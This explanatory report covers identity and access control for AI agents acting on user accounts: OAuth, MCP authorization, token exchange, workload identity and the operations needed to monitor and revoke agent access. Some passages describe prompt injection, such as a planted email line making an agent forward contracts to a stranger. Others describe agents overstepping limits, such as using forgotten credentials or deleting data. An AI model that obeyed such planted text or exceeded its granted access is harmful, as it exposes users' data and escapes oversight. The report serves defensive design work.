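# Common interfaces for monitoring, managing and protecting AI agents' access to user accounts, identity and data

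## What happens when an AI agent uses a person's account?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions on other systems for someone. It can buy a plane ticket, for example, rather than just answer a question about flights as a chatbot would. To do so it needs access to the person's accounts, which companies mostly designed for a person at a keyboard or an ordinary app with a fixed job. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for signing in, points out that this makes it less clear what the user consented to. A click on a button in an app is a fairly clear record of what the user wanted, but an agent starts from a loose instruction, perhaps a forwarded email thread with a line added at the top, and works out for itself which steps the instruction implies.

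Several parties are involved. The user is the person whose account, identity or data the agent uses. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The service is the website, app or platform that holds the account or data. Workplaces usually add an identity provider, the system that signs people in and confirms their identity to services. Employees know it as the company's single sign-on page.

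When a request arrives, services and identity providers establish who or what is making it (authentication) and decide what the requester may do (authorization). For example, a mail service can identify the calling program with certainty and still block it from deleting anything.

Suppose Ruth tells an agent to arrange her trip to a client meeting in Denver for under $600. The agent has to read her work email to find the meeting's time and place, add the trip to her calendar, and buy a ticket through her airline account. Her employer provides the email account and controls sign-in to it. Her calendar is a personal account with a different company, because it also contains her family's appointments. The airline account is also her own and has a saved payment card.

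### Three ways in

The crudest method is for Ruth to give the agent her password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as already common for both work and personal passwords.

A milder variant uses her browser session. When Ruth signs in to the airline's site, the site stores a cookie in her browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request so that she doesn't have to sign in again. Software that operates this browser looks like Ruth to the airline. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes a browser extension that reads the page, then clicks, types and fills in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. The extension is appealing partly because it works with old portals and internal tools that have no API, the programming interface through which software normally calls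 a service.

OpenAI offers a version with the browser on a remote computer. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, ChatGPT Work pauses while the user signs in through a secure form. The credentials go directly to the cloud browser, and the model doesn't receive them. OpenAI notes that cookies in ChatGPT agent persist between sessions, so the user can remain signed in after the task ends. OpenAI's Atlas browser also has a logged-out mode, in which OpenAI says the agent ignores existing cookies and doesn't log in to any account without specific approval. That mode would be enough for comparing fares, but not for buying on Ruth's account.

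Hiding the password from the model lowers the risk that the model leaks it, but the airline still sees only Ruth. This is called impersonation, because the agent acts with the user's credentials and appears to the service as the user. Under delegation, the agent acts for the user but remains visible as a separate party. South considers it nearly impossible for a service to tell a browser agent's actions from the user's own, and notes that such agents bypass any controls built into the service's API.

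OAuth, a standard that lets users give software access to an account without sharing the password, was developed in response to an earlier version of the same problem. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems that arise when apps collect passwords. The app has to store the password, usually in readable form, and gets far more access than it needs. The user cannot revoke one app's access without revoking access for all of them, and a break-in at any one app exposes everything the password protects. With OAuth, the software instead receives an access token, a digital credential that shows the service what the software is allowed to do.

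The agent can also have its own credential. Ruth's employer might register it in the company's systems and let it look up the travel policy. OAuth allows this only for resources that the software itself controls or that someone has arranged for it to access beforehand. The airline has no such arrangement with Ruth's agent, and a credential that identifies the agent does not show that Ruth sent it. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. It acknowledges that consumer uses are harder than workplace ones, because a company that deals with the public has little or no control over the identity of the agents that contact it.

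### The OAuth consent flow

An access token is the obvious choice for Ruth's work email. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft meant to replace the 2012 standard, describes how software obtains one. Besides the user, the software and the service, the process needs an authorization server, which obtains the user's approval and issues tokens. Either the service or a separate company may run this server. In Ruth's case, the mail service runs it, and her employer's identity provider handles the sign-in.

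1. The agent sends Ruth's browser to the authorization server. The link carries the agent's identifier, the kinds of access it wants, and the address to which the browser should return.
2. Ruth signs in there, with a second factor if her employer demands one. The agent never handles her password.
3. The authorization server shows a consent screen, which names the agent and lists the access it wants. Ruth approves.
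4. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent's registered address with an authorization code, a temporary credential that cannot itself open any mail.
5. The agent exchanges the code for an access token in a direct call to the authorization server, so the token never passes through the browser. It also sends a one-time secret whose fingerprint was in the original link. Someone who stole the code alone could not use it.
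6. The agent presents the access token to the mail service with each request. The mail service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and returns the messages.
7. The access token soon expires. If the authorization server also issued a refresh token, the agent trades that for a new access token without bothering Ruth.

The authorization server determines how long the agent's access lasts. Hardt and colleagues mention a server that keeps extending the refresh token as long as the software uses it at least once every seven days. Under that rule, one click gives an agent that checks Ruth's mail every morning access until somebody revokes it. The ordinary access token is also a bearer token, meaning anyone who obtains it can use it as the agent could.

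The mail service learns little about the agent from this flow. OAuth handles authorization and leaves authenticating the user to other protocols, such as OpenID Connect, which builds on it. OAuth also doesn't specify whether or how the authorization server verifies who is behind a piece of software, so the name on the consent screen is only as reliable as that server's checks. The identifier usually stands for a product, which thousands of people may be using, rather than the particular agent planning Ruth's trip. South found that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own action. One proposed remedy is to use tokens that name both the user and the agent.

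### What a scope can and cannot express

Each kind of access on the consent screen is a scope, a label on the access token that names something the agent is allowed to do. If Ruth's employer uses Gmail, the agent can choose from fourteen scopes in Google's list. One lets an app view messages and settings, another lets it send email, and a third lets it see headers and labels but not the text of messages. An agent whose token covers only viewing cannot send or delete anything through the API, even if it misreads its instructions.

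But the agent needs one thread about Denver, and the scope that lets it search for that thread gives it access to the whole mailbox. None of the fourteen scopes restricts an app to messages from a particular client or about a particular subject. The 600-dollar ceiling is even harder to express as a scope. An airline that accepted OAuth tokens could define a scope for buying tickets, but the ceiling would remain in Ruth's instruction, which only the agent reads. The airline could also define a scope for purchases below some amount, since OAuth leaves the definition of scopes to each authorization server. But it would have to think of the limit beforehand, and the label would have no meaning at another airline. Some extensions to OAuth can carry more detail than a fixed label.

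Scopes also apply regardless of why the agent makes a request. This matters because of prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. An email in Ruth's inbox might contain a line telling the agent to forward her contracts to a stranger. If the token covers reading and sending, the mail service will accept the request. Anthropic acknowledges that its protections against such attacks are not foolproof and advises users of its browser extension to avoid financial transactions, which would include buying a plane ticket.

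### The Model Context Protocol

The agent reaches the calendar through a further layer, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The MCP documentation compares it to a USB-C port. A developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers operations such as "create event" in a form a model can use, and any AI application with an MCP client can connect to it. In July 2026, when the current version came out, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported fourfold growth since the start of the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since they count copies of software and not working agents, but they clearly point to growing use.

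Access control in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is based on OAuth. The protocol's specification, *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. If a server on the web requires it, a client that calls without a token gets an error that points to the right authorization server and can list the scopes the client needs. The consent flow then runs much as it did for the mail. If Ruth has approved only reading and the agent tries to add an event, the server can refuse and specify the missing scope. The client should then ask for the old and new permissions together.

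The specification also forbids an MCP server from accepting or passing along tokens meant for anyone else. A server that is separate from the calendar service therefore needs a second credential to reach the calendar. MCP had not fully standardized this second connection when South examined the protocol in 2025, and developers often wrote their own solutions.

### Who sees the whole trip?

Suppose that the agent reads the mail with an OAuth token, writes to the calendar through an MCP server that a small third company runs, and buys the ticket in a cloud browser signed in as Ruth. This is roughly what each party can see:

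| Party | Work email | Calendar | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's identity provider | Ruth's sign-in | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mail service | Requests made with the agent's token | Nothing | Nothing |
| Company running the MCP server | Nothing | Requests from the agent, and its own calls to the calendar | Nothing |
| Calendar service | Nothing | Calls from the MCP server | Nothing |
| Airline | Nothing | Nothing | A purchase, apparently by Ruth |
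| Agent provider | Requests its agent sends | Requests to the MCP server, but not the server's calls to the calendar | Pages viewed and clicks made |

No party sees all three connections from end to end. The agent provider comes closest, but if it kept the record for everyone, Ruth and her employer would be relying on the same software they would want to check. The provider also knows nothing about a second agent, from another company, that Ruth lets into the same mailbox. If the provider's own agent runs on her laptop, the provider may see much less than the table suggests.

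The record of an agent's actions would still be scattered if the agent stopped using a browser. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, Tabata (2026) observes that one MCP client may connect to several servers, each with a different authorization server. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from a US think tank, makes the related point that each tool has information about only a narrow part of the work, so a small error in one can spread through the rest without anyone noticing where it began.

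### What a common interface is

A common interface is an agreed set of messages and operations for granting, limiting, observing and withdrawing an agent's access across different services. It has three tasks. Monitoring would let Ruth, and her employer for the work account, find out which agent read which messages and bought which ticket, and on whose authority. Managing covers granting, narrowing and revoking access, for instance by closing all three connections once the ticket is bought. Protecting covers data and credentials. For example, the client's emails should not end up in a form on the airline's website, or with whoever planted an instruction in the inbox.

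Doing one of these tasks well does not accomplish the others. If an agent mails contracts to a stranger, a complete log of its actions does not prevent the disclosure, and revoking its access the next day does not undo it.

Large services already offer permission pages that do a little of this. On Google's page for linked apps, an account holder can list the apps with access to the account, filter them by Google product, see what each may reach, remove that access and report an app for misuse. The page covers only Google accounts, so Ruth would need another page for her calendar, and the airline may not have one. An agent that works through her signed-in browser would not be listed, because it never asks for access as an app. The page shows what an app may reach, but not which messages it opened. Removing an app only stops future access. Google's *Learn about linked apps* warns that the app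 may keep the data it already has, and refers users to the app's website to have it deleted.

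## What would a common interface have to provide?

The requirements follow largely from problems that already occur. NIST's August 2026 post describes the shortcuts that companies and individuals take to get agents running quickly. Most of these shortcuts repeat mistakes that security specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate.

If Ruth shares her password with her agent, the airline cannot tell from its log which of them chose a wrong date. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it later. NIST singles out payments and health information as areas that depend on it. Similar confusion arises if Ruth runs an agent on her work laptop under her own user account. The agent can open whatever she can, and her employer will struggle to keep a central list of such agents. An interface would therefore have to give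 the agent an identity separate from Ruth's, and services would have to record both.

Developers also connect agents with API keys, strings of characters that a service accepts from anyone who sends them. These keys give broad access and turn up unprotected in configuration files and logs. They often work for a long time, even though the agent may exist for only a few minutes. Ruth's agent needs access for perhaps an afternoon, so its access should expire automatically, and somebody should be able to revoke it sooner. Stolen tokens cause similar problems, and in September NIST (2026) finalized guidelines to help organizations protect tokens from attackers.

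Broad permissions are riskier for an agent than for an ordinary app, which does the same few things every day. An agent may try one route after another until something works. NIST warns that an agent with broad access could delete entire datasets, and that even a tightly restricted agent might find forgotten credentials and use them. The service has to enforce the limits because the agent can't be relied on to interpret its instructions correctly.

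Asking the user to approve every action is a poor safeguard. Attackers already send people repeated sign-in prompts until someone approves one without looking. An agent that asks too often also teaches users to approve requests without looking.

South lists further gaps that would remain even if everyone followed good practice. Today's methods work fairly well when a single company controls all the systems and the user is present, but Ruth's trip involves accounts at three companies, and her agent may keep working after she closes her laptop. Her agent might also hand the flight search to another agent, and no clear mechanism exists for reducing permissions at each handover. No popular protocol covers a team that shares one agent in a chat channel when its members are allowed to see different files. Vendors are also developing their own identity systems for agents, which could force developers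 to build a separate connection for each. In comments to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the overall problem as a mismatch between the fine-grained control that people and agents expect and identity systems that are still maturing.

### How the existing lists compare

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST demonstration project. Its five areas of interest include identification, which would let a company's systems tell agents from people; authorization, which covers how agents receive rights and how systems enforce them; access delegation, which links an agent to a specific user; and logging and transparency, which links each action to the agent that took it.

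The remaining area, tracking data flows, covers only where prompts and other inputs came from, so that a system can judge the risk before the agent acts. This could show that an instruction to forward contracts came from a stranger's email rather than from Ruth, but it would not track the contracts after the agent sent them.

The paper's open questions are at least as useful as the five areas. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, to software whose actions are hard to predict. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent combines from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since moved on to design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management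 Systems* (Booth, 2026).

A research paper takes a wider view. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, are interested in shared systems outside the agent, which they compare to traffic lights and speed cameras, as opposed to driver training. They describe nine kinds, grouped by three functions:

- **Attribution** connects actions and properties to an agent or its user. It includes binding an agent to a legal identity, certifying claims about it, and giving it an ID.
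- **Interaction** shapes how agents deal with others. It includes separate channels for agent traffic, oversight layers through which a person can step in, protocols for communication between agents, and devices that hold agents to their commitments.
- **Response** deals with harm, through incident reports and through rollbacks that void or undo an agent's actions.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives the most detailed list, with nine principles. The coalition is an industry group whose contributors include people from Google, Amazon, Meta, IBM and PayPal. Agents should have their own identities and no permanent privileges. Their own rights should be distinct from those they exercise for a user. For higher-risk work, an agent's identity should be tied to its exact code and model, so that nobody can swap the model while the agent keeps its credentials.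 Every system a request passes through should check permissions, including the one that holds the data, and gateways between systems should enforce policy. A company should be able to reconstruct afterwards which agents it had and what they did. The last two principles are to reuse existing identity systems and to follow security and regulatory expectations.

| Requirement | Booth and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Coalition for Secure AI |
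|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish the agent | Yes | Yes, by agent ID | Yes, down to the running copy |
| Link it to a person or company | Yes | Yes | Yes, in credentials and logs |
| Grant and limit permissions | Yes | Not a separate item | Yes, in detail |
| Involve a person | Yes, where needed | Through oversight layers | For high-impact actions |
| Record actions | Yes | Partly, through IDs and oversight | Yes, with a list of log fields |
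| Report incidents to others | No | Yes | Mainly within the company |
| Withdraw access | Only as a question and a possible use of a standard | Through certificates and agent channels | Yes, including access passed to other agents |
| Follow data | Origin of inputs | Claims about how an agent handles data | Flags on agents that have touched sensitive data |
| Undo actions | No | Yes | No |
| Intended setting | Companies | Companies and the open internet | Companies |

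All three lists include distinguishing the agent from the person and preserving the connection between them. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence that having the agent impersonate the person is the wrong starting point, since the lists come from a government institute, academic researchers and the companies that sell these systems.

Their biggest omission concerns people like Ruth. Booth and colleagues restrict their first project to uses inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it could cover her work mailbox but not the airline's side of her purchase. The Coalition does consider unknown outside agents, and recommends verifiable, short-lived credentials and cautious defaults such as read-only access for them. But it excludes consumer privacy, and it assumes a company with administrators who register agents, write policies and read logs, which Ruth doesn't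 have at home. South's white paper also addresses consumer services, but relies mainly on the OAuth consent screen for them.

### Ten operations

Together, the lists give ten operations, each useful to Ruth only if the services she uses support it. In the table below, the caller starts the operation, and the answering party must carry it out or reply.

| Operation | Who calls it | Who must answer | What information passes | What goes wrong on the trip without it |
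|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | A service receiving a request | The agent, with proof from its provider or an identity provider | Which agent is calling, who runs it, and for whom it acts | The airline sees only Ruth |
| Grant | The agent asks; Ruth or her employer decides | The authorization server for each account | Permitted actions, limits and an end date | The agent needs Ruth's password |
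| Narrow | Ruth, her employer, or an agent handing on work | The authorization server and the service | The old permission and the smaller one | An agent hired to compare fares can read all her mail |
| Approve | The agent or service, before a serious step | Ruth, or her employer for the work account | The exact action, such as the flight, price and card | The agent buys a $740 ticket |
| Record | Each service as it acts; Ruth or her employer when reading the log | The services and the agent provider | Agent, user, action, time, and a reference shared across services | Nobody can link the ticket to the email that prompted it |
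| Notify | Whoever detects a problem | Ruth, her employer and the other services | Which agent, what happened, and how serious it is | The mail service blocks an attack, but the airline still takes the agent's orders |
| Suspend | Ruth, her employer or a service | The services and the agent provider | Which connections to pause, and until when | Ruth must leave a suspect agent running or set everything up again |
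| Revoke | Ruth or her employer | Every authorization server and service involved, and any agents further along | Which permission ends, and confirmation that it has ended | The agent can still edit her calendar next month |
| Trace data | Ruth, her employer or an investigator | The agent provider and everyone who received the data | Where the data came from and where it went | Client emails end up in an airline form unnoticed |
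| Correct or undo | Ruth, her employer or the affected service | The service where the action took place | The action, the correction, and whether reversal is possible | Ruth has to phone the airline about a wrong date |

Identification has to be precise enough for the other operations to work. Chan and colleagues use the term agent instance for a model and its supporting software as set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. If the airline knows only the name of the product, it can't suspend Ruth's agent without suspending everyone else's. An ID could also carry certificates, for example one stating that a person reviews the agent's actions, but a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy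 than those without.

In the Coalition's example of narrow permission, an agent that processes invoices can read invoices and purchase orders but can make payments only within strict limits. One sample rule lets it pay when it acts for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is 5,000 or less, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70. Ruth's agent could be limited in much the same way, to one airline, one traveler, the dates of the meeting, and no more than $600. If her agent passes the job to another agent, the Coalition says permissions should shrink at each step and must never exceed those of the person who delegated them. One threat the Coalition lists is that two agents can still combine permissions that are harmless separately, such as when one can read confidential mail and the other can post to the web.

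The Coalition recommends logging the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the decision and its reason, and the version of the policy that applied. A shared reference number connects events from the same piece of work, so someone could look up everything the agent did for Ruth on Tuesday, or reconstruct the steps from her instruction to the purchase. Otherwise, Ruth would have to match entries in the services' separate logs by their timestamps.

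Withdrawing access takes more than deleting one token. The Coalition wants revoking an agent's permission to also revoke any permission passed on from it to other agents. South adds that when a company retires an agent or suspects that someone has compromised it, the company should remove the agent's identity from all connected systems. Otherwise the agent could obtain new credentials. Suspension should be a separate operation, for when a user isn't sure whether something is wrong. If Ruth receives an odd alert during a meeting, she can pause the agent and investigate later without losing the permissions she set up.

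Whether an action can be undone depends heavily on the action. A calendar service can restore a deleted event, and an airline may cancel a ticket under its fare rules, but nobody can reverse the disclosure of a contract to a stranger. Chan and colleagues suggest that some reversals might depend on an auditor certifying that the agent was a victim of prompt injection. That sounds sensible for an expensive purchase such as a plane ticket, since the airline would otherwise have to take the customer's word that the agent was attacked. Such reversals would require good records, and probably somebody other than the agent provider who could examine them.

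The right to call these operations has to differ by account. Ruth's employer should be able to cut off the mailbox and has a fair claim to know which client messages the agent read. It has no obvious claim to her family calendar, even though the agent used both for the same trip. A "stop" button for the agent should therefore close only the work connection when the employer presses it, but all three connections when Ruth does.

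Some of these features would be useful even before the industry agrees on a standard. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent ID helps only if other parties recognize it, but oversight layers and rollbacks can limit the damage from a malfunction even if few companies adopt them. Ruth's agent provider could already offer a pause button and a confirmation step, though only for its own agent.

### Where the requirements conflict

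A shared reference number lets Ruth's employer reconstruct what happened to a client's email, but it would also let anyone who obtained the logs connect her client work, family appointments and travel. After a recent standards meeting where engineers discussed identifying agents, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked why anyone wants to identify them and what that means for the people behind them. The answer differs by service. The airline needs Ruth's name to sell her a ticket, but a site that just shows fares might need to know only that some accountable person is behind the request.

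Chan and colleagues similarly stress that binding an agent to a legal identity doesn't require publishing that identity. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when needed, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. This would create another store of personal information that someone could break into, and they leave open who should be allowed to request a name, and when. They also warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers. Logs tied to agent IDs are also a security risk, because a thief could use them to pick out valuable targets and learn which websites an agent visits, then plant malicious instructions there. The Coalition's logging requirements would need much more privacy protection before they suited consumers.

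Keeping records can also conflict with deleting data. The Coalition wants logs that nobody can alter, but it also wants companies to erase or properly handle sensitive data when they retire an agent. If the log contains the text of a client's email, a company can't fully do both. It could instead log a reference to the message, which would still show that the agent read it. But if someone later deletes the message, an investigator may be unable to establish what the agent disclosed.

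Keeping permissions narrow makes it harder to keep prompts few. Under the strictest version of least privilege, Ruth would approve the search for the Denver thread, then each message, then each airline page. South expects users to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. Granting all permissions at the start avoids this, but the grant has to be broad because nobody knows beforehand which steps the agent will need.

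Rules like the one for invoices are a partial solution. The agent acts freely within stated limits and asks only before crossing one, so it would buy Ruth a $540 ticket without asking but check with her before buying one for $740. NIST mentions a related idea, in which the user approves a "flight plan" of the agent's actions. Both reduce interruptions, but somebody has to set sensible limits. A finance department has policies and staff for that, but Ruth has only a sentence she typed in a hurry. Software could turn her sentence into limits for her to confirm, although a mistake in them would affect every later step.

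An agent may also need approval hours after Ruth gave her instruction. South describes a method that sends the request to her phone, with a description of the action, while the agent gets on with other work. Ruth can then respond while she is away, but she still has to understand the request. She can't judge "Allow calendar access?" without knowing what the agent plans to do, but she can answer "Buy the 8:10 flight to Denver on Tuesday for $740, $140 over your limit?" The approve operation therefore has to carry the details of the action as well as a yes or no.

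Finally, cutting an agent off quickly can leave a task half done. The Coalition allows a grace period for operations already under way, but favors speed when the risk is high. It also wants gateways for highly capable agents to block requests if the checks fail, and then to halt the agent or bring in a person. Suppose Ruth's agent is changing her flight and has canceled the old ticket but not yet booked the new one. Her employer, worried about the mailbox, then revokes the agent's access everywhere, which leaves Ruth without a seat. With separate controls for each account, the employer would have cut off only the agent's access to the mail. If Ruth had revoked the access everywhere herself, the airline should have told her in its reply that the new booking was unfinished.

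## How can a service know which agent is calling, and for whom?

When an agent impersonates Ruth, the airline can't tell whether she, the agent or a thief booked the wrong date. It also can't block the agent without locking Ruth out, or check whether other customers who use the same agent have had the same trouble.

Companies often have trouble telling which of their own agents is calling, and for whom. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards and products, cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate parties in their identity systems. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, so their logs may not even show which person was responsible.

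Under delegation, the agent needs a credential that identifies both Ruth and itself. OAuth has had a standard way to issue one since 2020.

### A token that identifies both

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how software can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops OAuth and many other internet standards, published the document. Tokens often take the form of a JSON Web Token, a short list of labeled fields that the issuer signs so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Decoded, the token that lets Ruth's agent read her work email might look like this:

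```json
{
  "iss": "mail-authorization-server",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "iat": 1796486400,
  "exp": 1796490000,
  "act": {
    "iss": "agent-provider",
    "sub": "trip-agent-4821"
  }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The "act" field identifies the actor, the party making the request. "act" has its own "iss" (issuer) field because "trip-agent-4821" means something only in the agent provider's system. The outer "iss" is the server that issued the token, and "aud" (audience) is the service that should accept it. The two long numbers are the issue and expiry times, an hour apart, in seconds since the start of 1970.

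The agent obtains this token as follows:

1. Ruth signs in and approves the agent's access. The agent now holds a token about her, the subject token. This can include a "may_act" field, which lists the agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The agent gets a token about itself from its provider, the actor token.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the mail service's authorization server and asks for a new token for reading mail. It should also authenticate itself at this point. Otherwise a thief with Ruth's token could trade it for further ones.
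4. The authorization server checks both tokens. It uses "may_act", or its own rules, to decide whether this agent may act for Ruth.
5. The authorization server issues the new token, which the agent presents to the mail service. The mail service can then record both Ruth and the agent in its log.

However, support for token exchange doesn't guarantee delegation. The actor token is optional, and an agent that sends only Ruth's token can get back only a token that impersonates her. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the authorization server may issue a new one that doesn't identify both Ruth and the agent. Revoking Ruth's original token cancels the new one only if the server's operator has added that feature.

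The token also doesn't show what Ruth asked for. If a planted email gets the agent to read her contracts, the fields will still correctly list Ruth and her agent. Her employer will at least know that the agent opened them, and can investigate the agent to find the cause.

### When the agent passes work to another agent

Suppose the trip agent asks a specialized mail-search agent to find the Denver thread. The mail-search agent takes the token it receives, adds an actor token of its own, and goes through another exchange. The relevant part of the result looks like this:

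```json
{
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-search-agent-77",
    "act": {
      "sub": "trip-agent-4821"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is making the current request, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. An investigator can follow the chain from Ruth to the trip agent to the mail-search agent.

When the mail service decides whether to allow a request, Jones and colleagues require it to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors in the chain as purely informational. Suppose Ruth's employer has banned the trip agent for leaking data. The mail service must still decide as if the trip agent weren't in the chain. The authorization server could enforce the ban by refusing the second exchange, but the standard leaves such rules to whoever runs the server.

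The agents don't sign their steps either. The authorization server writes the chain, and the mail service has to trust that the chain is correct. That may be acceptable when one company runs everything, but a chain that crosses companies depends on each authorization server copying the earlier entries accurately. South wants the final service to be able to verify the whole path back to the user cryptographically. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the 2020 standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a chain. They propose six alternatives. Some disclose every actor, while others disclose only some actors or only the current one. A company might prefer to disclose less because a full chain would reveal its suppliers to every service its agents call.

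"Act" also doesn't indicate what kind of party the actor is. In the standard's example, the actor appears to be a human administrator. A mail service therefore needs more information if it wants to treat AI agents more cautiously than Ruth's assistant. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a field that classifies the actor and a consistent way to write "act" in different types of token. Companies now use their own conventions, so one company's service may not be able to interpret another's tokens.

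### What "the agent" refers to

The label "trip-agent-4821" could refer to the product Ruth chose, her copy of it, or the process running on a server this afternoon. Identifying each of these serves a different purpose.

| Identity | On Ruth's trip | How a service might learn it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The travel-agent product | The OAuth client identifier | Which of its thousands of users is involved |
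| Agent instance | Ruth's copy, with her settings and memory | An identifier from the agent provider | Which process is running it now |
| Running process | The copy working on a server this afternoon | A short-lived credential from the system that started it | Whose trip it is working on |
| Agent provider | The company that runs the agent | Its web domain or signing key | Which agent and which customer |
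| User | Ruth | The "sub" field | Whether she or the agent acted |

Blocking the whole product would be too broad, but if the airline blocks only the running process, the provider's system may start a replacement within minutes. To stop only Ruth's agent, the airline needs an identifier that stays the same when the process restarts and that the provider never gives to another customer's agent.

An ordinary OAuth token can identify an agent without a token exchange, by listing it as the client that requested the token. McGuinness distinguishes that client from the actor, because a client identifier represents a registration with the authorization server. If the provider registers its product once, all its customers' agents share a client identifier, and only the "act" field distinguishes them.

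None of these identities guarantees good behavior. Otsuka and colleagues stress that someone can manipulate an agent's instructions or abuse its tools without changing the underlying model. The agent's credentials would also remain valid.

### Workload identity

Companies have long had to identify software that runs without a person present, such as a payroll program that calls a database at night. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025) defines a workload as a running instance of software that executes for a specific purpose, and an agent fits this definition.

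The best-established approach is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. When a workload starts, a separate component collects evidence about it, such as where it is running and which system launched it. If the evidence meets the company's rules, the component issues a short-lived credential with a fresh cryptographic key and renews it automatically, so developers no longer have to leave a permanent API key in a configuration file.

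The IETF's WIMSE working group is turning this approach into a general standard. API Evangelist, a site that follows API standards, counts eight revisions of the group's architecture since April 2024 but no finished standard. Otsuka and colleagues nevertheless rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as the most mature option for authenticating agents. Their main reservation is that a workload credential identifies the process but can't be used to predict what it will do next.

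The approach also depends on control of the computers where agents run. Ruth's employer can inspect an agent in its own cloud before issuing a credential, but the airline can't inspect the agent provider's servers. South regards this as a significant obstacle, because agents have to prove their identity to companies that can't see where they run. An agent on Ruth's laptop is harder still to verify, since no company may be able to vouch for it.

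### Proving that a token wasn't stolen

The token in the first example is still a bearer token, so a thief who copied it could read Ruth's mail for up to an hour. The remedy is to tie the token to a key that the agent never shares.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is an OAuth extension that does this. The agent creates a private and a public key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the agent sends a proof signed with the private key. The proof contains the type of request, its destination address, and a unique number. The mail service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. A thief who has only the token can't produce a new proof.

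HTTP Message Signatures, another IETF standard, let the agent sign parts of each request. If the signature covers a digest of the content, a mail service can detect that a program in between has changed an email's recipient. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends signatures or similar proofs where requests pass through gateways. Mutual TLS, the older alternative, authenticates the connection rather than the request, and a gateway often ends one connection and starts another. Browser agents can also sign their requests to ordinary websites.

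Services have to reject old proofs and repeated numbers because an attacker might record a signed request and send it again. These checks don't help if someone manipulates the real agent, because it will sign a harmful request with its real key. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials so that a planted instruction can't make the model disclose them, but the instruction could still cause the agent to make a bad request.

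### How MCP clients came to identify themselves

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol as open source in November 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and the initial design had no authentication. The omission mattered less for a program on the user's own computer than for one that anyone on the web could call.

The March 2025 version of MCP added authorization based on OAuth 2.1. In June, the protocol's developers separated the MCP server from the authorization server that issues its tokens. They also required clients to specify which MCP server a token is for. Otherwise, a malicious calendar server might take the token Ruth's agent sent it and use it elsewhere.

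Developers using OAuth traditionally register an app with each authorization server beforehand, which is impractical when any MCP client may need to connect to any server. MCP originally relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client requests an identifier from the server. South considers this a critical security flaw because it creates large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or company. Attackers can also overwhelm a server with registrations.

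Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed using a web address as the identifier. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended the method in its November version, and the July 2026 version deprecates dynamic registration, though older systems can still use it. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes the new method:

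1. The agent provider publishes a short document at a web address it controls. The document contains the product's name and the addresses to which a browser may return after the user approves access.
2. The agent gives the document's address as its client identifier.
3. The authorization server fetches the document. It checks that the identifier inside matches the document's address exactly, and that the requested return address is on the list.
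4. The authorization server shows Ruth the product's name on the consent screen. It can also refuse products from web domains it doesn't trust.

An impostor can still call its product "ChatGPT" but can't publish the document on OpenAI's domain. This protects Ruth only if the authorization server checks the domain or shows it to her. The same identifier also works with every authorization server that supports the method.

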